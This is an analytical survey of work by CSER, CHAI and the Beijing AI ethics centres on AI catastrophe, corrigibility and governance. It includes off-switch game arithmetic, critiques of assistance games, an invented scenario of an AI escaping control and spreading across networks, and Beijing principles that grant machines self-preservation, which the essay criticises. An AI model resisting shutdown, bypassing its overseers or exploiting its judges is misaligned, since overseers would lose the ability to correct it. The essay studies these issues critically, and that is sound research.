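- **The global spread.** A regional crop failure is not a global catastrophe. Harm becomes global through natural processes such as winds and ocean currents, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or through replicators, which are things that copy themselves. A virus is a replicator, and so are a computer worm and an ideology.
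- **The failure of prevention or mitigation.** People may fail as individuals, in their dealings with one another, through their institutions, or at a level above any single institution, as when states cannot agree.

We could not prevent a large asteroid impact because we lack the technology to deflect the asteroid. The impact would spread dust around the world through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight would ruin the food system. A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war would start differently but could have the same result. Avin and colleagues conclude that methods of producing food without sunlight may deserve more attention than they would if each risk were considered separately. They add that a measure does not deserve priority just because it helps against several risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

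The last part of the classification covers how societies fail. Avin and colleagues discuss the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power plant, which involved both a natural disaster and an institutional weakness. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it, and officials moved between the regulator and the companies. Another example is a pandemic, which may begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases or because a laboratory accidentally released a virus. The two kinds of pandemic may spread in the same way but call for different precautions.

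Avin and colleagues include "weaponised artificial intelligence" among the eight scenarios they place in their scheme. The scheme's three parts might apply to an invented case in which a government builds an AI system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. The system escapes its operators' control, copies itself from one network to another and shuts down power grids in many countries.

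| Part of the disaster | In the invented AI case |
|---|---|
| Critical system | Electricity fails first, followed by water, hospitals and food distribution |
| Global spread | The internet carries the program, which copies itself as a worm does |
| Individual failure | An engineer underestimates what the system can do |
| Failure between people | Colleagues who have doubts keep quiet |
| Institutional failure | The agency that checks the system is also the one that wants to use it |
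| Failure above institutions | Rival states have no agreed way to warn one another |

Some precautions that follow from the table would not have to be invented for AI. Power companies could keep manual controls and make sure they can disconnect their equipment from the internet, which would also help against human hackers and ordinary software faults. A government could adopt both measures without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

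However, the classification works less well if the AI is highly capable. An asteroid does not change course when people build a shelter, but a machine pursuing a goal might switch to another route when one is blocked, or attack several critical systems at once. A list of separate routes would then be a poor guide to what it would do. The classification also starts with the harm and works outwards, so it is of little help with alignment.

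### Recent work on AI

CSER's recent AI work also focuses more on the society around AI than on the design of AI systems. In 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* still described the centre's task as understanding extreme risks from new technologies and human activity, and developing methods for evaluating future risks.

In 2026, Amadae told Feder about a bond index that a CSER researcher had developed to help large investors monitor where their money goes, so that they can decide not to invest in, for example, fossil fuels or AI. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, so if enough investors refused to buy AI companies' bonds, those companies might have to pay more to borrow and might build more slowly. The effect would probably be small while other lenders were eager to replace those investors.

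In April 2024 CSER announced that Alexandru Marcoci had won funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, under a programme for testing AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks". An agent here is a program built on a language model that can carry out a task in several steps, such as searching for information and then acting on it. Unlike a horizon scan, such tests yield results that other researchers can check.

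Earlier policy work included a report on computer hardware, publicised in the University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts*. The report identified chips and data centres as perhaps the most effective targets for policies to reduce risk. Officials can count chips and inspect buildings, but software is harder to control because anyone with a copy of a program can make another. A separate set of recommendations proposed an international "red team" of hackers to look for weaknesses in AI systems, and rewards for people who find biases in algorithms.

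These projects fit a view that Daniel Holz, who runs the similar laboratory in Chicago, described to Feder. He said that people who worry about AI are usually worried about "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command or cyberattacks. If he is right, a centre with experts on several dangers has an advantage. Someone who thinks the main danger is a misaligned superintelligence would find CSER's approach incomplete, since better institutions might only delay a disaster caused by the AI itself.

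### Lists and predictions

Both the horizon scan and the classification are open to the objection that they produce lists nobody can test, and that expert endorsement is no substitute for a test. For example, Kemp and colleagues expected the engineering of agricultural microbes to be most relevant in five to ten years, but did not state what would have to happen by then for the expectation to count as correct.

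The 2017 scan can be partly checked because Kemp and colleagues report later developments in four of its 20 issues: the editing of human genes, military spending on bioengineering, crops with more efficient photosynthesis, and adaptable vaccine technologies. The gene-editing forecast held up well. The group had expected gene editing to matter within five years, and about a year later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited. The vaccine forecast was only partly right. As the group had foreseen, many of the candidate vaccines against COVID-19 came from technologies first developed for other diseases, but it had placed this issue more than ten years ahead, and the pandemic began about two years after the list came out. These four successes or partial successes count in the group's favour, but they were not a random sample, and Kemp and colleagues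 did not score the other 16 issues.

Kemp and colleagues reply that horizon scanning is meant to prepare society and need not forecast exactly what will happen. This is a reasonable defence. If a scan warns of cloud labs and the labs then start to check their customers, the feared attack may never happen, which makes a successful warning hard to tell from a useless one. The participants could reduce this problem by adding a few predictions that can be tested later, such as that most cloud labs will check the purpose of an order by a certain year. Kemp and colleagues also suggest pairing later scans with systematic reviews of their accuracy.

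*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study from outside CSER, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. For 18 of them, the experts estimated a chance above 10 per cent of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The risks they considered most important included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the concentration of power and false information.

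These estimates are easier to prove wrong than anything in the bioengineering scan. If each of the 18 risks had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, so the estimates imply a lower chance than that, but five years without a catastrophe would still be a reason to doubt the panel. However, the study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A very expensive software failure could meet the financial threshold without killing anybody, so even accurate forecasts would reveal little about the risk of extinction.

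## The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley

CHAI studies how to build safer machines, which engineers cannot learn from expert estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Its characteristic method is mathematical. Researchers describe a simple situation with one person and one machine, state what each of them knows, and calculate what the machine would do. This precision makes proofs possible, and CHAI's stated aim is "provably beneficial" systems. CHAI says the meaning of "beneficial" depends on what people are like, so the work also needs the social sciences.

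### Machines with fixed objectives

Designers usually give an AI system a fixed objective, such as winning a game of chess, and the system pursues it as well as it can. Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder, thinks this becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people are bad at stating what they want. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the wish ruined him. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, begins with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who cannot interfere effectively with a machine must make certain that it pursues "the purpose which we really desire".

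A bad objective is worse when the machine is certain that it is correct. Such a machine has nothing to learn from a person who tries to stop it, and it has the reason to avoid shutdown that FHI's researchers described. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee would therefore have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself, contrary to what some people had argued. Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only purpose is to serve people's preferences and which are uncertain what those preferences are.

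### The assistance game

An assistance game is a formal model of such a machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". It has two players, a human and a machine, and these rules:

- Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions.
- Only the human knows θ (theta), the quantity that fixes how much each outcome is worth to her.
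- The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ, and the human knows these probabilities.
- Both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The machine therefore does well only if the human does, but it cannot read the score directly.

The machine learns about θ by watching what the human does. Inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique for inferring people's aims from their behaviour, had two faults. A machine that copied a person's aims might try to get coffee for itself. The technique also assumed that people act as efficiently as they can, but someone who is teaching slows down, explains and shows the learner things she would otherwise skip.

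In a toy example from the same paper, a person and then a robot each take one turn at making paperclips and staples. The person can make two items, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she maximises the value of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 in total. A robot that expects her to choose this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. It takes the middle of that range, 0.25, as its estimate and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her.

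She does better by making one of each. This reduces the reward from her own turn by 0.02, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that her preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Her teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared reward, without explicit instructions to do either.

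Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a navigation task with 500 different sets of preferences. The robot inferred the preferences more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. The teachers were also programs, so the experiment doesn't show how real people teach, but it does suggest that a machine will misread people if it is wrong about why they act as they do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which contributes to the same theory, argues more generally that what a machine should conclude from one human action depends on the human's whole strategy.

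Finding the best strategies takes a lot of computation, though the game is easier than most games with hidden information because only θ is hidden. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human has full information to cut the computation by an exponential factor. It also drops the assumption that she is perfectly rational.

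### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the assistance game to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine has a plan and can carry it out at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the machine manages a company's computers and wants to reorganise all the files. It believes that the plan is worth +40 to the human with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper.) The options are then worth:

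- acting at once: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−60) = 0
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a human who never errs: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24
- waiting for a human who errs 10 per cent of the time either way: 0.6 × 0.9 × 40 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−60) = 21.6 − 2.4 = 19.2

Waiting is best because the human usually stops the plan when it is bad and allows it when it is good. The machine leaves the switch alone because the human's decision contains information about what she wants, not because a rule tells it to obey. If it treated her decision as random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

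Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that, if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

A machine that is certain the plan is worth +40, however, gets 40 by acting and only 0.9 × 40 = 36 by waiting for the human, who errs 10 per cent of the time. It no longer has a reason to defer to her. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine that is certain and wrong would also have no reason to defer.

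Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine should be exactly as uncertain about what people want as the evidence warrants. Making it as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because a machine with no information about what people want has no basis for choosing which plan to propose. The resulting loss grows with the number of plans available.

The off-switch game turns FHI's argument about shutdown into a calculation and identifies a condition under which that argument fails. A critic can change one assumption, recalculate and show exactly where the result no longer holds, which is hard to do with a philosophical essay or an expert's score. But the method leaves out much of what FHI and CSER study. A proof about one machine and one person doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe or ensure that a company or government will build the machine it describes.

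### Machines that have learned enough

The best-known objection comes from MIRI, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses it as a reply to CHAI. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a machine uncertain about its true target can do even better by observing us until it has learned the target than by letting us correct it. It would then have no further reason to defer.

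For example, with the numbers above, if the machine assigns probability *p* to the plan being good, acting is worth 100*p* − 60, and waiting for the human who errs one time in ten is worth 42*p* − 6.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a faultless human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 24 | 19.2 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 36 | 31.8 |
| 0.95 | 35 | 38 | 33.9 |
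| 1.00 | 40 | 40 | 36 |

Once *p* passes about 0.93, the machine scores higher by ignoring the fallible human. Waiting for a faultless human is never worse than acting alone, but its advantage shrinks as the machine learns, so even a small penalty for asking can outweigh it. If the penalty were 5 points, a machine that was 95 per cent sure would act and get 35 rather than wait and get 33.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) identifies three assumptions behind the original result: the human and the machine interact only once, the human is rational, and she loses nothing by giving feedback. Small changes to these assumptions can produce a machine that is no longer "corrigible", meaning that it no longer lets people correct it or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limitation of their own game, in which the human's decision is the only source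 of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

Freedman and Gleave also argue, in partial defence, that corrigibility may be a matter of degree and that a nearly corrigible machine might still avoid the most catastrophic outcomes. The arithmetic in the example supports this. If the bad outcome were −6,000 instead of −60, the machine would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure before it stopped waiting for the fallible human. A machine with accurate beliefs would therefore keep asking longest about the most dangerous plans.

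Another reply is that a machine that has really learned what people want should disobey some orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a Berkeley paper, concludes that in the long term machines should decide intelligently when to obey, because a machine with a perfect model of our preferences can always do better than one that obeys blindly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may depend on them, and on that view the toddler's car is not a failure.

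MIRI's objection therefore matters most if the machine can be confident and wrong. If its beliefs were always accurate, it would do little harm by no longer deferring to humans. But an off switch is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the machine's beliefs.

### Errors in the machine's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, examines such an error. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and normally the machine would learn from the human which action to take. But in one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, so the machine adds 52 when θ is 1 instead of subtracting it. It then calculates that the risky action is always worth at least 2, and ignores the human's advice.

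In 5 per cent of cases, the error occurs and θ is 1, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and the human would be better off without the machine.

Letting the human command a shutdown does not help, because the faulty machine ignores that too. In Carey's next case, engineers hard-wire the machine to obey. The human can then achieve an expected result of 0.9, but the danger returns if the machine finds a way to avoid the situations in which the command works. The engineers could offer the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then it would shut down even when nothing was wrong. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

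*Should Robots be Obedient?* gives a partial answer. A machine whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant extras obeys more. Designers who want to err on the side of obedience should therefore give the machine a richer model. The paper also describes how a machine can notice that its model is missing something. The machine should nearly always want to follow a person's first order, so if it does not, it has reason to distrust the model. Carey responds to such proposals that a system which handles some errors will still be incorrigible with respect to the others. Full protection would require a machine to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and nobody knows how to compute that.

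The model of the human can be wrong as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), call the original mathematical assumptions typically unrealistic and solve the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might hold. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), list conditions that together ensure that a machine of this kind accepts shutdown when it should. Among them are that the machine knows everything the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, a condition real operators will often fail to meet.

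*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more philosophical objection. A machine in an assistance game is uncertain about a person's preferences but assumes they are consistent. If some human values cannot be measured against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed, there may be no true θ to learn.

CHAI's approach can withstand a mild version of this objection. In the file example, waiting beats acting as long as the human misjudges the plan less than half the time, so she does not need a precise value for every outcome. The objection is harder to answer when people disagree about what counts as an error, or when one person gives different answers on different days. Somebody must then decide whose judgement, and which judgement, fixes the value of θ before the calculation can start.

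### When the machine knows more than the person

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows, which is least likely for the machines that worry CHAI most. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by CHAI researchers, removes this assumption and finds that even a machine that shares a perfectly rational person's goals may bypass her.

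In their main example, a person wants a machine to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on only one version, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
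| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the average value of running it is (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is (−1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2, so she agrees. Refusing is worth 0, so the expected value across the two versions is (0 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.

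They do better if the machine runs the older code without asking and asks her only about the newer code. She then knows that any request concerns the newer code, and agrees only if she has version 2.0. The expected value is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. She benefits on average, although the machine bypasses her in half of all cases.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can make the machine defer to her less. In a variant of the example, the machine always waits when the person knows only whether her system is some kind of version 1 or version 2. When she learns the exact version number, the best strategy is for the machine to run one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. Her better information lets the two divide the work more effectively, which in this case means the machine waits less.

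Limited communication can also backfire. In some games, giving the machine one more message it can send changes its best strategy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. If it can tell the human everything it has observed, however, always waiting is again among the best strategies. This is an argument for machines that can report all their information intelligibly, although a very capable machine may have far more information than a person could take in.

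The machine bypasses the person only when that raises her expected payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. For example, she may also care about keeping control, which the 7/4 figure does not include. They acknowledge that their model still assumes one round, a rational person and free feedback, and that nobody knows how often such cases arise outside their examples.

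Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* responds by giving up the single shared payoff. The machine has five objectives in a strict order of priority, with deference and access to the off switch ahead of its task, so that success at the task cannot compensate for disobedience. Nayebi offers a proof that this works in the partially observable game. In the file example, such a machine would presumably always wait, which would yield 1 instead of 7/4. Russell's approach was meant to avoid making obedience a separate rule, so Nayebi's design is an alternative to it.

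### Minecraft and language models

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which a grant to CHAI partly funded, used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, following a plan that the assistant cannot see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

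With a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

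They solved this by separating prediction from action. AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network predicts the hidden plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose what to do. The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Simulated people who pursued the goal almost perfectly built much faster than real ones, and those who only imitated recorded players built too slowly. A simulated person that combined imitation with planning came closest to the recordings of five real players.

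Working with that simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation, similar to an early stage of commercial chatbot training, built about 3 per cent and saved the person roughly four actions.

Real participants then rated each assistant's helpfulness on a five-point scale. AssistanceZero scored 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

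This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that they beat the methods companies use. The imitation-trained assistant had learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper, though it had also practised predicting moves in 10,000 simulated ones. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the full method companies use to train most chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because it does not fit a two-player game. They also did not give the person an off switch. The experiment measured how helpful the assistant was, and the assistant's response to a broken block is only a mild form of the deference that matters for safety.

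In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a model can earn approval by fooling its judges, and that it has little reason to ask what the user really wants. In an assistance game, the model and the user share a reward that depends on whether the user reaches her goal, so a deceptive answer that left her worse off would earn no reward.

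They outlined how a company could train a language model this way but had not yet tried it. Each message in a conversation would be a move. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. The assistant would then have a reason to look for faults the user had not noticed and to ask questions when a request was unclear.

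However, a language model acting as judge can make mistakes, and an assistant could learn to exploit them as it might exploit a human judge's. The written tasks would also have to cover what real users want, or Carey's worry about a model with something missing would apply again. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the off-switch game as artificial because the machine never learns the person's preferences, and replaces it with a game in which the person communicates them. But it keeps Russell's central claim that, if people are not perfectly rational, a machine will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. Ordinary neural networks may therefore be unsuitable in this respect too, since a standard network that outputs a single prediction does not represent that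 uncertainty.

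## The Beijing centres' work on principles, surveys and red lines

Zeng starts from the same worry as CHAI, that people may put the wrong purpose into a machine. Zeng's *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from late 2020, repeats the warning from Norbert Wiener that opens CHAI's paper on assistance games. One of Zeng's examples is the software that plans routes for food couriers in China. When some riders delivered faster, it set the same pace for the others and penalised those who were late. The software does not account for the risk that riders will die breaking traffic rules to save time.

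CHAI would treat this as a bad objective and make the machine uncertain about what people want. Zeng concludes that today's machines process information without understanding it, and he looks for safety in machines that do understand.

### Zeng's map of visions

On one slide, Zeng places the main visions of AI between two poles, "human-centric" and "ecology/cosmos-centric". He includes Berkeley's "human-compatible AI", MIRI's "friendly AI" and the European Union's "trustworthy AI", and calls his own vision "AI for optimizing symbiosis". In the human-centric view, a good machine serves people, while the ecology-centric view treats people as part of a larger living whole to which future machines may also belong. Zeng had already drawn this contrast as a member of the committee behind China's national AI governance principles, when he said in CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*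 (2019) that many companies were taking human-centric approaches but China wanted to promote harmony between people and ecology.

Another slide lists three views of AI: as a tool, a partner, and a competitor or enemy. The words "Most Countries in Western Society" appear beside the last. Zeng traces his idea of harmony to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE and compares it with the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of ubuntu.

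Younas (2025), who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, draws a similar contrast in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*. Younas argues that many religious and cultural traditions tell of powerful beings who live among people and later change or withdraw without destroying humanity. Such stories may affect how people would receive a superintelligence, but they are not evidence of how it would behave.

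The map also overstates the distance between Zeng and CHAI at Berkeley. The machine in CHAI's assistance game is already a kind of partner, but the model has no place for interests of the machine's own. Zeng thinks that some future machines will be alive and have interests that people ought to respect.

### Comparing published principles

The ethics centre's oldest documented project compares sets of AI principles written by others. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 sets, 13 from academic and non-profit bodies, ten from industry and four from governments. They chose ten topics, such as fairness, privacy, safety and superintelligence, and listed keywords for each.

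Different organisations use different words for the same idea, so Zeng and his co-authors extended the lists with word2vec. This technique turns each word into a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. A standard measure of how similar two lists *a* and *b* are is

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by similarity and kept only those above the first word that plainly meant something else. A set of principles "covered" a topic if it contained any word on the topic's extended list.

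Only one of the 27 sets covered all ten topics. Most did not consider human-level AI or superintelligence. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, while governments wrote less about accountability than academic bodies did. The finding about governments is weak because two of the four government documents came from the same Japanese ministry.

A more basic limit is that the method treats a document that mentions safety once as covering the topic just as fully as one that explains how to test for it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that words can mislead, since "race" may refer to an arms race or to racial bias, and "transparency" may serve fairness in one document and safety in another. They also say that a gap in coverage may only reflect a different emphasis.

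According to Zeng's slides, the collection had grown to 76 sets by October 2020, and none covered more than 70 per cent of a more detailed list of topics. He inferred that principles should complete one another instead of competing. Combining them can fill gaps, but it can't resolve contradictions, such as over whether an AI may refuse a human order. One document in the original collection, from the engineering association IEEE, recommends that AI always remain subordinate to human judgement and control. Zeng and his co-authors recommend moving from human-centred principles to "harmonious" ones that consider people and future AI together as "cognitive living systems".

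Younas used the same collection, by then more than 100 documents, and found a deep convergence on values such as fairness and human dignity. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European principles, is more sceptical and treats the apparent consensus among such documents as a reason to look harder at the philosophy behind them. Younas accepts that fairness may mean equal rights in one tradition and social harmony in another, and thinks it enough that each recognises fairness as a question worth addressing. That agreement is much weaker than a deep convergence on values, and would not settle a dispute about a particular machine.

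As lead drafter of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), Zeng could act on his own recommendations. The principles encourage continuous research on the potential risks of human-level AI and superintelligence, a subject he had found missing elsewhere. They were otherwise mostly conventional. *From What to How* (2019), a review of AI ethics tools, found that the Beijing principles bore a "remarkable similarity" to the framework common to European and international documents. Zeng's differences with the human-centred visions therefore appear mainly in his writing about future AI.

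### Rules for living with machines

The fullest statement of his alternative is the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which Zeng, Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang drafted for the long-term centre. Zeng, Lu and Sun imagine a society with at least nine forms of life. Humans, animals and plants already exist. The other six are people with technologically enhanced intelligence, digital copies of people, human-level AI, superintelligence, artificial animals and artificial plants. The drafters leave out present-day AI because they regard it as a lifeless tool.

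Eleven of the principles apply to human-level AI and superintelligence, six to humans, and five to both. Under these principles, the machines should have consciousness, emotions, and at least as much empathy and altruism as people. They must respect privacy, obey the law and avoid harming humans. Humans should treat other forms of life as they would wish those forms to treat them. People and machines should draft the laws of their shared society together.

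The drafters are hopeful because they think a superintelligence that surpasses people in every cognitive ability will probably surpass them in social intelligence too, "especially in terms of empathy and altruism". But a swindler can understand what others feel without caring about them, and FHI's orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, directly contradicts the drafters' inference. Their principles partly answer this objection by telling designers to build in empathy and altruism rather than wait for them to appear, but the outcome then depends on an unsolved engineering problem.

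Zeng now sounds less confident. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he hopes that superintelligence will be "super-altruistic" but asks what would happen if it were "super-malevolent". He thinks training from human feedback will probably fail for superintelligence, and would like a machine to develop moral intuition and empathy on its own. For now, he thinks it is better to slow down.

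Two of the 2023 principles deal with survival. Under one, a machine should protect its own existence as long as this doesn't endanger humans or other intelligent beings, unless it breaks the law and a legal decision ends its life. Under the other, humans should not, for their own benefit, threaten the survival of human-level AI and superintelligence as groups, unless those groups pose "an extreme existential risk to human existence".

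These clauses give the machine a reason to avoid shutdown. FHI's researchers expected such a reason to arise by accident, and CHAI has tried to design systems without it. An operator might want to switch off a superintelligent system because its answers have become strange, even though she has no proof of danger and the system has broken no law. In CHAI's basic model, her decision is itself evidence that the system should stop, but under the Beijing principles the system could reasonably object. Under the principles, humans should also respect the privacy of an AI that poses no actual challenge to human safety, although inspecting it may be the only way to find out whether it does.

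One possible defence of these rules is that they apply only to beings that are conscious and have already earned trust. If such machines ever exist, it might be seriously wrong to switch one off because it is inconvenient. But the principles give no test for consciousness, trustworthiness or "extreme" risk, so it would be hard to know when the rules apply.

### What Chinese respondents thought

The two centres have also surveyed people in China on these questions. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the results of a mid-2021 questionnaire about "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level. Of 1,032 valid respondents, 68.41 per cent thought that strong AI posed an existential risk, and 77.13 per cent thought that people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent must have held both opinions.

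Most respondents were not AI specialists, but they were not typical of China's population either. The researchers shared the questionnaire partly through their WeChat contacts, and more than half of the respondents worked in AI or another science. Still, the result is some evidence against the slide's association of fear of AI with Western society.

Zeng and Sun also suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than foreign ones do, but this does not follow from their data. They compare the year by which 90 per cent of foreign experts expected it with the 89 per cent of Chinese respondents who chose any date, including "after 2120", which has no upper limit.

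In the Jamestown Foundation's later *Survey*, however, students at elite Chinese universities ranked AI lowest among possible existential threats to humanity. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a person can think that AI might end humanity and still consider nuclear war more likely to. A version of the *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that, of the harms AI could do, surveillance worried the students most.

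The centres' best-known survey was about an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. Within about a week the centres had collected 566 anonymous online answers, which they reported in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*. All the percentages below except the last are the centres' own, and the headcounts are calculated from them.

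| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause research on all large models | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Not reported | 6.88% | 39 |

The first two rows add up to 33.04 per cent in favour of some pause, which is 14 more people than were against. Even in a random sample of 566, each share could be off by about four percentage points, and this sample was self-selected. Of those who answered, 92 per cent already knew about large AI models.

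Respondents agreed much more about regulation. An ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, according to 90.81 per cent of all respondents and 82.66 per cent of those who opposed the pause. But the question gave no cost or requirements for the framework, and a company could support one that required only a yearly report and oppose one that let an inspector stop a launch.

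The centres report the figure of 45.71 per cent in two incompatible ways. They first write that 45.71 per cent of the people who opposed the pause worked with large models, and later that 45.71 per cent of the people who worked with large models opposed it. Only the second version fits the other numbers. There were 173 opponents, and no whole number of them makes 45.71 per cent. If there were 70 practitioners, 32 of them would be 45.71 per cent, and 57 would be the 81.43 per cent who supported mandatory frameworks. Practitioners would then make up only about 18.5 per cent of the opponents. Readers of the first version would wrongly conclude that nearly half of the opposition came from people with a professional interest in continuing the work.

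Zeng had signed the letter himself. He told the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that a pause was necessary but that six months would not be long enough (Shen, 2023). The survey report does not mention his signature, and it should have, even though more respondents opposed the specific pause he had signed for than supported it.

Comparisons with polls elsewhere are also risky. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults a similar question on 3 April, but first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have increased support.

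### Red lines against extinction

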